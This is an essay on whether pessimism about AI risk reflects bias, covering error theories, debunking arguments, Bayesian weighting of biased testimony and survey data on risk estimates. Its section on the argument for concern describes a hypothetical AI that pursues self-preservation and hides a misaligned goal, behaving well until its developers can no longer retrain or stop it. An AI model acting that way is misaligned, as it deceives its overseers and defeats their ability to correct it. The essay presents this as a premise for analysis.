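# Is pessimism about AI a bias? Psychological and social explanations and how to test them

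## What an error theory of AI pessimism claims, and about whom

AI pessimism is a high estimate of the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does severe harm, for instance by killing everyone or taking control of the world from humans. A cheerful person can be a pessimist in this sense. Many people in the field give high estimates. Many of their colleagues think these estimates are far too high, and some also try to explain how well-informed people came to believe them. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, did so in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the October 30, 2024 Halloween issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch. He asks why some people who know AI well warn of human extinction and of machines deciding to "take over", and he looks for the answer in incentives and habits of mind.

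An account like Ng's is an error theory. It assumes that a belief is mistaken and explains why people hold it by something other than good evidence. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth, who prefers the phrase "theory of error", gives an example in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*. A child sees a stick standing in water and believes that it is bent. An adult who replies that the stick is straight has identified a mistake but has not explained it. The adult explains it by adding that a straight stick looks bent to people whenever it stands in water, and that the child has seen too few sticks in water to know better. Smyth points out that this explanation does not entail that the child is wrong. The adult assumes that the child is wrong, and has to support the assumption in some other way, such as by pulling the stick out.

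Moral philosophers use "error theory" for a different view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, a moral error theorist thinks that moral judgments are meant to be true but are systematically false, because nothing has the property of being morally wrong. Atheists take a similar view of statements about God. Jonas Olson notes that philosophers have also defended error theories about numbers, colour and personal identity. A critic of AI pessimism makes a narrower claim. He accepts that some estimates of AI risk are correct but thinks a certain group's estimates are wrong.

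His use of the term has a precedent in the dispute over free will. Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, offered an error theory for the intuition that nobody can be free if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Feltz and Millan (2015), in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions*, offered one for the opposite intuition, that people can be free even then. Either side can evidently offer an error theory for the other's intuition, so having one does not settle who is right.

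### Three claims, each of which can fail alone

Anyone who offers an error theory of AI pessimism makes three claims:

1. A particular group holds a particular estimate.
2. That estimate is too high.
3. A named cause other than evidence produced it.

Critics often get the claim about the group wrong. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an August 2023 Pew Research survey in which more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The essay attributes this unease to status quo bias (people overvalue what they already have) and a general avoidance of uncertainty. Even if that explanation is right, and the usual estimates of extinction risk are much too high, the critic has still not explained those estimates, because people can be more concerned than excited about AI while thinking of spam or a relative's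 job rather than extinction.

The claim of error can fail while the other two hold. Research on free will again provides an example. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to hold an agent responsible for a concrete act even in a universe where everything is determined, but tend to give the opposite answer when the question is abstract. They attributed the concrete answers to emotion, which they thought distorted people's judgment. *Explaining Compatibilist Intuitions About Moral Responsibility* criticizes their theory, objecting first that emotion's role in producing an intuition does not justify calling the intuition an error. Similarly, a researcher may have started to worry about AI after a frightening film, but their current estimate of a 20 percent chance of disaster may still be a fair reading of the arguments.

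In his 2024 letter, Ng assumes that pessimism about AI is mistaken. He had asserted this a year earlier in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, whose subtitle called human extinction from AI unlikely. The psychological explanation gives readers who doubt that claim no reason to accept it.

Calling an estimate "too high" also requires a standard to compare it with, such as a base rate, a forecasting record or an assessment of the arguments. Sometimes critics use their own estimate. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who argue that AI is easy to control, put the risk of human extinction from it at about 1 percent, as the researcher Steven Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Measured against that figure, an estimate of 10 percent is ten times too high. But pessimists dispute the 1 percent figure, so the comparison won't persuade them unless Pope and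 Belrose's arguments for it do.

The remaining claim is about what causes the pessimism. Suppose an engineer watches AI systems improve quickly for two years, projects that pace forward and arrives at an alarming estimate. Progress then slows. Her estimate was too high, but she based it on evidence, and more evidence would correct it. A critic who blamed a bias would be wrong about the cause. Jonathan Ichikawa, writing about how philosophers explain intuitions away, adds that the explanation must not rely on the intuition being true. The same condition applies here, because saying that people fear AI because they have noticed it is dangerous would explain their fear without giving them a reason to abandon it.

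### Which people, and which belief

Critics of AI pessimism often write about "people" who fear AI, and the word covers at least five groups. Members of the general public answer pollsters' questions, usually about feelings or policies and only sometimes about probabilities. Machine-learning researchers design and study systems that learn from data, and most of them don't work on AI's dangers. AI safety specialists study how advanced systems could go wrong and how to prevent it, and many chose the subject because they were already worried about it. Staff at laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable systems and have a financial interest in them. Forecasters make predictions that are later scored. The best of them, called superforecasters, have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts but may know little about AI.

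These populations overlap (a safety specialist at Anthropic belongs to at least two of them), so it is easy to shift from one to another. Frank Landymore does this within a few lines of *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, an article in the online magazine Futurism. He begins with top figures in the AI industry and moves on to the scientists attending NeurIPS, a large research conference. Some of those scientists work for the industry, but others teach at universities and have no shares to protect, so an explanation based on company money would apply to only some of them.

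The populations also give different estimates of AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander collected some in March 2023 for *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. The average person working on AI alignment gave an estimate at least three times as high as the median machine-learning researcher's. His figures are old and informally gathered, but they show why nobody can check the claim that "the experts are too pessimistic" without knowing which experts are meant.

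Different pessimistic beliefs about AI are as easy to confuse as the different people who hold them. Someone may expect AI to cause human extinction, expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive, expect to lose a job to it, or merely feel uneasy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides who do not clearly distinguish between kinds of harm. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without noting the shifts. Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the risk, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential" only for extinction. Philosophers often define an existential catastrophe slightly more widely, as human extinction or a collapse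 from which humanity never recovers, and this definition is more useful for interpreting estimates.

Even people who believe in extinction from AI can have different reasons. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes. In the first, people do the killing with AI's help, for example by using it to design a pathogen that spreads more easily than any natural one. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human survival. A critic may be right that the fear of rogue machines comes from a habit of seeing minds where there are none. But a biologist can worry about a terrorist using a chatbot without thinking the chatbot has a mind, so this explanation doesn't account for her worry.

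For these reasons, a cause that fits one population may not fit another. The aversion to novelty described in *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* could explain the pessimism of someone who met AI in the news and would prefer things to stay as they were, but it is a poor explanation for a safety specialist, who works with these systems every day and is long used to them. Specialists also disagree with one another. The estimates in Alexander's list, all from people who take the danger seriously, run from 2 percent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. If both men are about equally familiar with the technology, its novelty can't explain the difference between their estimates.

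Smyth calls this the problem of explanatory symmetry. He is writing about moral disagreement, but the point also applies to disagreement about AI. If a process works the same way on people who got a question right and people who got it wrong, it does not explain the difference between them. A critic of pessimism needs to identify a difference between pessimists and everyone else that affects how reliably each side forms beliefs. For example, if the pessimists lived in Berkeley and their opponents in Toronto, the critic would still have to show that living in Berkeley makes people worse at judging AI.

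### The argument for concern

The belief that critics most want to explain has an argument behind it. Stripped down, it has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than people are.
2. Training may not give those systems the goals that their developers intend.
3. Many different goals reward gaining power.
4. Correction may come too late.

The first premise concerns superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all kinds of thinking, including planning and persuasion. Writers often place a stage before it called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. Some expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it, and that this process would repeat. The premise does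 not depend on this feedback loop, though slower progress would give people more time to notice trouble.

The second premise rests on how developers make these systems. They set up training, an automatic process that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The result is a system that scored well. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. Alexander illustrates a failure of alignment with a system trained to bake cake, which ends up with the goal of producing a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this goal to 94 percent, and a strange crystal that interests no human satisfies it to 99.9 percent. As long as the system can make only cake, nobody can tell that its goal is something else.

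The third premise is called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one worth having as a step towards something else. Whatever a system finally wants, it will get less of it if someone switches it off, and more with extra money, computing power or skill. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own thinking and keeping one's present goals as instrumental goals. The premise doesn't assume that the system is malicious or wants power for its own sake.

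The fourth premise builds on the third. Developers normally find a product's faults by watching it fail, and then repair them. A system that wants crystals and understands that its makers would retrain it if they knew has a reason to keep baking cake until they can no longer stop it. By then it may also be better than they are at predicting what they will try.

Taken together, the premises support the conclusion that humanity might permanently lose control of its future and might not survive the loss. How likely that is depends on how much of each premise a person accepts. Read each one as a flat statement that the thing will happen, and suppose that a reader gives each a 50 percent chance, granting those before it. The chain then comes to about 6 percent. At 90 percent apiece it comes to about 66. A gap of 40 points on each premise has turned into a gap of more than tenfold at the end, and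 nobody in the example is frightened or following a crowd. (The sum covers only this one route; deaths through deliberate misuse would come on top.)

Opponents can reject different premises of the argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, rejects the second premise. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Alexander mainly doubts the fourth. He expects more or less cooperative systems as clever as the greatest human scientists to arrive before any system able to kill everyone, and to help people prepare for it. He still put the chance of dying at around 33 percent, so a person can reject much of the argument and remain a pessimist by most standards.

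### What to ask, and in what order

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares answer the charge of temperament directly in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reply is that the way to find out who is right is to look at the actual arguments, and that splitting the difference between two plausible stories is no substitute. Ng, who disagrees with them about nearly everything else here, ends his letter close to the same place: he calls any particular person's motives hard to guess and says that arguments on the substance carry the most weight. Neither remark makes error theories worthless. They do suggest taking the psychology late, since a satisfying story about why people believe something can easily pass for proof that they are wrong. An assessor can go in this order:

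1. Whose estimate is it, of which harm, and by what date?
2. How much of the estimate do the four premises support on their own?
3. Against which yardstick is the estimate too high, and would the pessimists accept that yardstick?
4. Does the cause operate in this population, strongly enough to matter, and does it separate the pessimists from their equally informed opponents?
5. If the cause does operate, what follows? It might give a reason to trust the belief less (philosophers call this a debunking argument), or it might be mere biography.
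6. Would the same questions, put to the optimists, turn up a cause just as good?

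## When explaining a belief counts against it

Even if a critic correctly identifies the cause of someone's fear of AI, it does not follow that AI is safe. Inferring that a claim is false from how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe the fallacy as confusing the context of discovery (how someone arrived at an idea) with the context of justification (what supports it). The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though the daydream was not evidence for it.

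The word "because" causes some of the confusion, since it can introduce a reason for a belief or only a cause of it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory is both a cause of his belief and a reason for it. Someone who tells a worried engineer "you just believe that because you read science fiction" has named only a cause, but the remark sounds as if the engineer had no reasons.

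In an essay of the 1940s, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis described a related habit of assuming that people are wrong and going straight to explaining how they got that way. He called it Bulverism, after an invented founder named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that he says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that refuting people is unnecessary. Lewis's rule was to show that a person is wrong before explaining the mistake. An error theory of AI pessimism follows this rule only if there are grounds besides the explanation itself for calling the belief an error.

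A post on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who worry about AI write, traced the fear of AI to early childhood trauma. One commenter, who was not an alarmist and expected the world of 2028 to look mostly like the present, agreed with some of the post's general advice but thought the talk of trauma was too much like what Lewis called Bulverism. The post's author denied this and hoped to name signs that would later show everyone whether the theory was loosely right or simply wrong.

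Another commenter tested the charge by writing it out in steps. One person makes an argument. A second person assumes that the first must be wrong because of some motive or trait, and concludes that the argument is flawed. In this case, the argument was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could plausibly take over by 2030, which comes from the scenario *AI 2027*, and the trait was trauma. The post seemed to fit this pattern and went further, implying that the frightened people could not judge the argument for themselves. The commenter objected that people outside LessWrong make the same argument, and that its quality shouldn't depend on whether a traumatized member or a stranger makes it.

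This objection works against anyone who rejects the argument because of the trauma. It doesn't address the further claim that frightened people judge such arguments badly, which could be true. But the author's defence is weaker than it looks. If little has changed by 2028, the forecast of a takeover by 2030 will look worse, but this won't be evidence that trauma caused the fear, because the forecast would look just as bad if the forecasters had made an honest miscalculation.

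### The form of a debunking argument

Bulver assumes the error. A debunking argument, properly made, does not need to, because its conclusion is only that a belief deserves less trust. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the standard form:

1. *Causal premise.* A certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process does not track the truth.
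3. *Conclusion.* The person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth if the beliefs it produces depend, in the right way, on the facts. Kahane calls a process that does not do this "off track". Someone who settles a question by tossing a coin uses an off-track process, and so does a doting mother who would admire her son's behavior whatever he did. If she learns this, she has a reason to stop relying on her grounds for thinking well of his behavior, which philosophers call an undermining defeater, but she does not thereby have evidence that he behaves badly.

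The causal premise is much harder to establish than it sounds. Every belief has accidents somewhere in its history. If Einstein had been a better musician, Kahane notes, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, and this is no reason to doubt the theory. The off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. He illustrates the difficulty with the suggestion that Karl Marx owed his views on alienation to a painful skin disease, said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease played a part, it may only have drawn Marx's attention to something that he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have set him looking for reasons, and he may have found good ones, which then kept the belief going for the rest of his life. (If the disease also distorted his search for reasons, he was merely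 rationalizing, and the debunker is back in business.)

A critic of AI pessimism therefore has to explain why people hold their estimates now, not just how they first became interested. In another LessWrong discussion of this point, a commenter remarked that if a nineteenth-century writer had already anticipated the core of today's fears, those fears could not depend in any deep way on the details of modern machine learning, and might instead come from a general distaste for artificial life. One reply compared this to saying that, since Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane had nothing to do with engineering. The commenter answered that the remark applied only to people who think disaster more likely than not, and that settling the technical arguments probably would not change these people's minds.

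That narrower claim may well be true of some people. But the age of an idea shows only that a person *could* reach it without modern evidence. A researcher might give disaster a 5 percent chance because of the old, general argument that creating something smarter than oneself is risky, then raise that to 30 percent after watching how current systems behave. The old argument explains the initial 5 percent, but the debunker still has to explain the increase.

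The epistemic premise needs its own support, but critics often leave the premise out because it seems obvious. Kahane lists pessimism, meaning a gloomy temperament, among the influences that distort belief, along with self-interest and vanity. Fear is a less clear case, because people's fear of things like cliff edges and oncoming lorries usually rises with the danger. Whether fear of an unfamiliar technology does too is an open question, and the critic can't answer it by pointing out that fear is an emotion. The critic needs some evidence that people who fear advanced AI would be about as frightened if it were easy to control.

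Kahane stresses that debunking is purely negative. It can show that a person is not justified in believing something, but not that the belief is false, and the opposite belief may have a debunking explanation too. He also distinguishes whether someone's belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be. Marx, for example, may have held his view for bad reasons even though better ones were available in his own books.

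Kahane thinks that in ethics, reasons often run out and people fall back on intuitions with nothing further to support them, so a debunker who discredits the intuition can leave the belief with no support. By contrast, some parts of the arguments about AI can be checked, such as whether a system with almost any goal would be less likely to achieve it if somebody switched the system off. But the probability a person gives each premise of the argument for concern often rests on something close to a hunch. Nobody has a formula that shows whether the chance of training going wrong is 90 percent or 50, and differences of that size compound across the four premises. Debunking would therefore do the most damage if a critic could show that temperament determines these estimates.

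### Influences on one's own beliefs

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

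In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) takes up Cohen's worry. She defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that has affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. Everyone's beliefs have such influences, so if each one made a belief irrational, hardly any belief would be rational. Ronald Dworkin argued instead that if Cohen has good reasons, he can count himself lucky that his education led him to them.

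Against Dworkin, Vavova imagines an experiment. Researchers show you a short video and then some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, which you know nothing about. You find the evidence in its favor overwhelming and buy a puppy for your grandmother. The researchers then write to explain that the video contained subliminal cues for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues suggested. They can't tell you which half you were in. If you replied that pet therapy does work, that you remember the data, and that you were therefore lucky, you would be using the belief in question to support itself. The experimenter can reasonably say "how lucky that I wasn't primed" because she has no particular reason to think she was, whereas you have been told there is a 50 percent chance that you were.

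She draws from this case the principle that you should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led you to it. Cohen regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good at training philosophers, both before and after his studies. At least one school must have been leading its students astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have become less confident in his view. If he had known that Harvard's W. V. Quine was magnetic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was boring, he could reasonably have suspected that Harvard's students were more likely to be following a guru, and kept his view.

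According to Vavova, White holds that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief gives reason for doubt only because it draws attention to something else, chiefly disagreement. He considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but attributes the worry to the disagreement that intelligent people would express if they were there. Vavova answers that a worry can remain even where nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, the lack of dissent would not reassure anyone who found out. She holds that disagreement and irrelevant influence are both evidence of error, and that a person can get either without the other.

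They also differ over how much independence to demand. White considers a stricter rule, under which people must lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to think that they are *right*. He distrusts this rule because it would undermine nearly every belief, since nobody can prove independently that he isn't a brain in a vat. He infers that people must sometimes be allowed to trust their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova thinks that this allows too much. Her principle applies only when there is positive evidence of an ordinary mistake, so she can reject the primed subject's reply without being led into general scepticism.

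Her position seems more useful for disputes about AI, where the suspected influences are ordinary and local. A safety researcher might reflect that, if she had accepted a job in another city, she would now put the chance of human extinction from AI at 2 percent instead of 30. She should ask whether she has any reason, apart from the arguments about AI, to think her own workplace is the better judge. If she has none, she should hold the 30 percent less firmly. That doesn't mean she should move to 2 percent, since her counterpart in the other city is in the same position. The 30 percent could also be too low. Vavova stresses that nobody can correct for an influence without knowing how it has worked, and that confidence might go down, go up or stay the same.

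Some discoveries about where a belief came from are too slight to justify even that much revision. Yarandi (2023) uses the term "gray cases" for discoveries that give the believer cause for worry but don't justify giving up the belief. He thinks the believer then has a reason to address the worry, for example by reviewing the evidence. An alarmed reader who remembers first meeting the subject in a thriller is probably in this position, and could reread the arguments in an afternoon.

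### Calling other people biased

Critics of AI pessimism seldom examine themselves and usually want to know whether they can disregard someone else. Ballantyne (2015) takes up this question in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. He observes that most of what people believe comes from the word of others, and that they often reject what they hear by attributing a bias to the speaker. He calls this debunking, and asks whether, and how often, it can help someone rationally keep a belief when others disagree.

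The move can sometimes work. If a tobacco company's scientist disagrees with me about lung cancer, his employer gives me a reason to discount his view that doesn't depend on my own opinion of cigarettes. If White is right that disagreement is the real source of trouble, a sound charge of bias against dissenters removes the pressure their disagreement creates. *Bias Defended*, a reply to several critics of a philosophical account of bias, contains the related claim that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist the sceptical pressure of disagreement.

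Biased people usually think they are unbiased, so a critic who calls pessimists biased may be biased too, as the parenthesis in Ballantyne's title, "(Including Ourselves)", suggests. The critic has to meet Smyth's demand for a difference between the two sides, and he can't do that by claiming that the pessimists have reached the wrong answer. "They must be biased, because no clear-headed person could think extinction likely" fails for the same reason as the primed subject's reply about the puppy. A layperson choosing between two camps of experts runs a similar risk, since his own politics may affect which camp looks biased to him. A charge of bias that meets the standard will usually concern something an outsider could check without taking a side on AI, such as who pays whom, or how often each camp's earlier forecasts came true.

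### How far a discredited endorsement should move a reader

Suppose the critic is right that a group's belief in some claim about AI owes a lot to bias. A small calculation shows how much less likely a reader should now think the claim is, and the limit of that reduction.

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 5 percent probability, called the prior, before learning what the group thinks. The group then endorses the claim, which it would do with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 50 would be true and 950 false, and the group would endorse 45 of the true ones and 285 of the false ones. Since 45 of the 330 endorsed claims would be true, the reader's new estimate should be 13.6 percent. The likelihood ratio here is 3, meaning that the endorsement is three times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

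Bias affects the second probability. A group drawn to alarming claims will endorse more of the false ones, while its rate of endorsing true ones may stay at 0.9.

| Chance that the group endorses the claim if it is false | Likelihood ratio | True claims among those it endorses | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 45 of 330 | 13.6% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 45 of 615 | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 45 of 900 | 5% |

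The bottom row assumes the critic is completely right. The group would be just as likely to endorse the claim whether or not it was true, so its endorsement is no evidence either way, and the reader's estimate returns to 5 percent rather than falling to zero. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, made the same point about attitudes that evolution gave to everyone. People would have such an attitude even if it were unjustified, so the fact that everyone has it is no evidence that it is justified, which leaves open whether it is. Kahane finds this conclusion too weak for some moral beliefs, whose only support was intuition, but there is nearly always other evidence to consider for a claim about what AI systems will do.

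The middle row also describes a reader who suspects bias but isn't sure of it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the group judges soundly (a figure of 0.3) and that bias entirely determines its judgment (a figure of 0.9). The average is 0.6, and her estimate is 7.3 percent. In Vavova's experiment, where subjects have a 50 percent chance of having been primed, an observer relying on their opinions should adjust for that chance in the same way.

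To lower the reader's estimate below 5 percent this way, the critic would have to show that the group is *more* likely to endorse the claim when it is false. If the group had a 0.6 probability of endorsing a true claim and a 0.9 probability of endorsing a false one, the estimate would drop to about 3.4 percent. But groups that reliably favor false claims over true ones are rare, and a fondness for bad news wouldn't produce one, because it is just as strong when the news is true.

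Evidence about AI bears directly on the claim of danger, whereas news of the group's bias is evidence only about the group. Suppose a method for controlling advanced AI succeeds in a trial, and that such a success has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is false and 0.2 if it is true. Starting again from 5 percent, the reader should lower her estimate to about 1.3 percent. Critics who think the right figure is a tenth of a percent need evidence of this kind, or an argument that 5 percent was too high to begin with.

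The example treats the group as a single witness, but how much each further member adds depends on whether the members judged separately or copied one another. It also assumes that the reader's prior of 5 percent did not depend on the group. If she arrived at it by reading the group's essays and discounting for exaggeration, the critic's success undermines her prior too, and she will have to work out a new one.

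### Readers who can check the arguments and readers who can't

A mathematician who has checked a proof line by line has little use for the information that its author was drunk when he wrote it, because she can see for herself whether the proof is valid. Her neighbour knows no mathematics and was going to believe the theorem on the author's word, so the author's drunkenness should matter a good deal to him.

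Readers of the arguments about AI differ in the same way. Suppose a reader has gone through the case for concern, premise by premise, and estimated the risk at 20 percent. She then learns that a group of specialists who read the same papers finds the danger serious. If she raises her estimate much because of this, she counts the papers twice, once through her own reading and once through theirs. Since their agreement gave her little reason to raise her estimate, she has little reason to lower it on learning that they are biased.

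She might still learn something from their testimony. Staff at an AI laboratory may have watched an unreleased system misbehave, and can report what they saw even if they are not free to publish it. Specialists may also notice a flaw she has missed, so their agreement is a modest check on her competence. In either case, their reliability matters again, and so does anything that impairs it. Arguments about AI are also less rigorous than proofs. She can verify a line of algebra, but assigning 70 percent to a premise takes judgment, and her personal history affects her judgment as much as theirs affects their own.

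Most people lack the time or training to assess the arguments in full, so they have to judge whether an expert's beliefs are likely to be true. Looking into the expert's incentives or record is a reasonable way to do this, and it isn't a fallacy as long as they use what they find to decide how much weight to give the expert's word. If they discovered that every alarmed expert was untrustworthy, they would be back to the view they held before hearing from those experts, which might be an estimate of 5 percent or no settled opinion.

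Many readers fall in between, able to judge some premises for themselves but not others. A lawyer with no technical background can judge from her experience with clients whether an agent with almost any aim would benefit from more money and fewer restrictions. But she can't judge how often training gives a system goals that its developers did not intend, so she has to rely on people who study training. If a critic shows that those people would report trouble whether or not there was any, she should stop counting their report as evidence, but she need not change her view of the first premise.

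## Checking whether the pessimism is excessive

It is hard even to find out what people believe about the dangers of AI, because pollsters and researchers have asked about different disasters in different words, and the wording affects the answers.

### The public

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the public put the chance at 35 percent, the median expert at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent.

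A few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 42 percent of the public expected a positive effect, against 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. The public was therefore more pessimistic than the better-informed groups about AI in general, but less worried about a specific disaster. Anyone who attributes the general pessimism to exaggerated fear has to explain this difference.

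*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53 percent of 1,770 American adults said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. People may mean different probabilities by "somewhat likely", so this result doesn't show that most of them are extreme pessimists. One person may mean a 60 percent chance, and another may mean 5 percent, which is high for an outcome this severe.

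Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem. In a public survey connected with its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who estimated extinction risk as odds ("1 in so many") gave answers about a million times lower than people who used percentages. That is enough to turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. In the comments on the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, whereas odds make them think of lotteries. Another suspected that the effect came from the very unlikely events the Institute had offered as examples. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among experts, most of whom already had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used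 to probabilities. That is plausible, but as the first reader replied, an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter a great deal.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. After the group removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

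The main question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The middle half of answers ranged from 1 percent to 25 percent, according to figures quoted by Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The question has no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 10 percent is not the median researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. A future in which everybody lives comfortably but machines make all the important decisions forever might also count.

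An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected to how AI Impacts had framed the question in the previous round. AI Impacts tests its wording by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions, one of which asks only about the next hundred years. Its *FAQ* reports that in 2023 all three produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. Every respondent also got another question, reproduced in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, which asks them to assume that machines surpass humans and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes running from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These checks show that small changes of wording make little difference to the median, but they can't detect a bias common to all the versions, which asking for percentages may introduce.

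Larger changes to a question do change the answers, sometimes by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, researchers gave a 50 percent chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two dates are hard to reconcile, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why they are so far apart. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the 10 percent median, because a researcher can give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fake videos, which she sees every week.

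Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually hopeful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Self-selection can have large effects when people come because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the event. Their median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the figure from researchers in 2023. The organisers had added a remark to the question about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may explain part of the difference.

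### Forecasters in 2026 and 2022

In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert put the probability at 0.3 percent for 2030 and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1 percent, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. For 2100, their estimates were 5 percent and 2.4 percent.

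Those answers average over the possible speeds of progress. If progress stays slow until 2030 and AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert's figure for 2100 is 2 percent. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10 percent.

"Experts give AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance" can refer to different estimates. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey was estimating the chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time, while the median panel expert was assuming rapid progress. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts questioned for the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 percent chance of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, if nobody introduces further safeguards. A bad enough cyberattack could meet that threshold without killing anyone.

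The Institute had asked similar questions in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 forecasters revised their forecasts, argued in teams and wrote out their reasons over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reverses the two numbers, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the others studied subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics.

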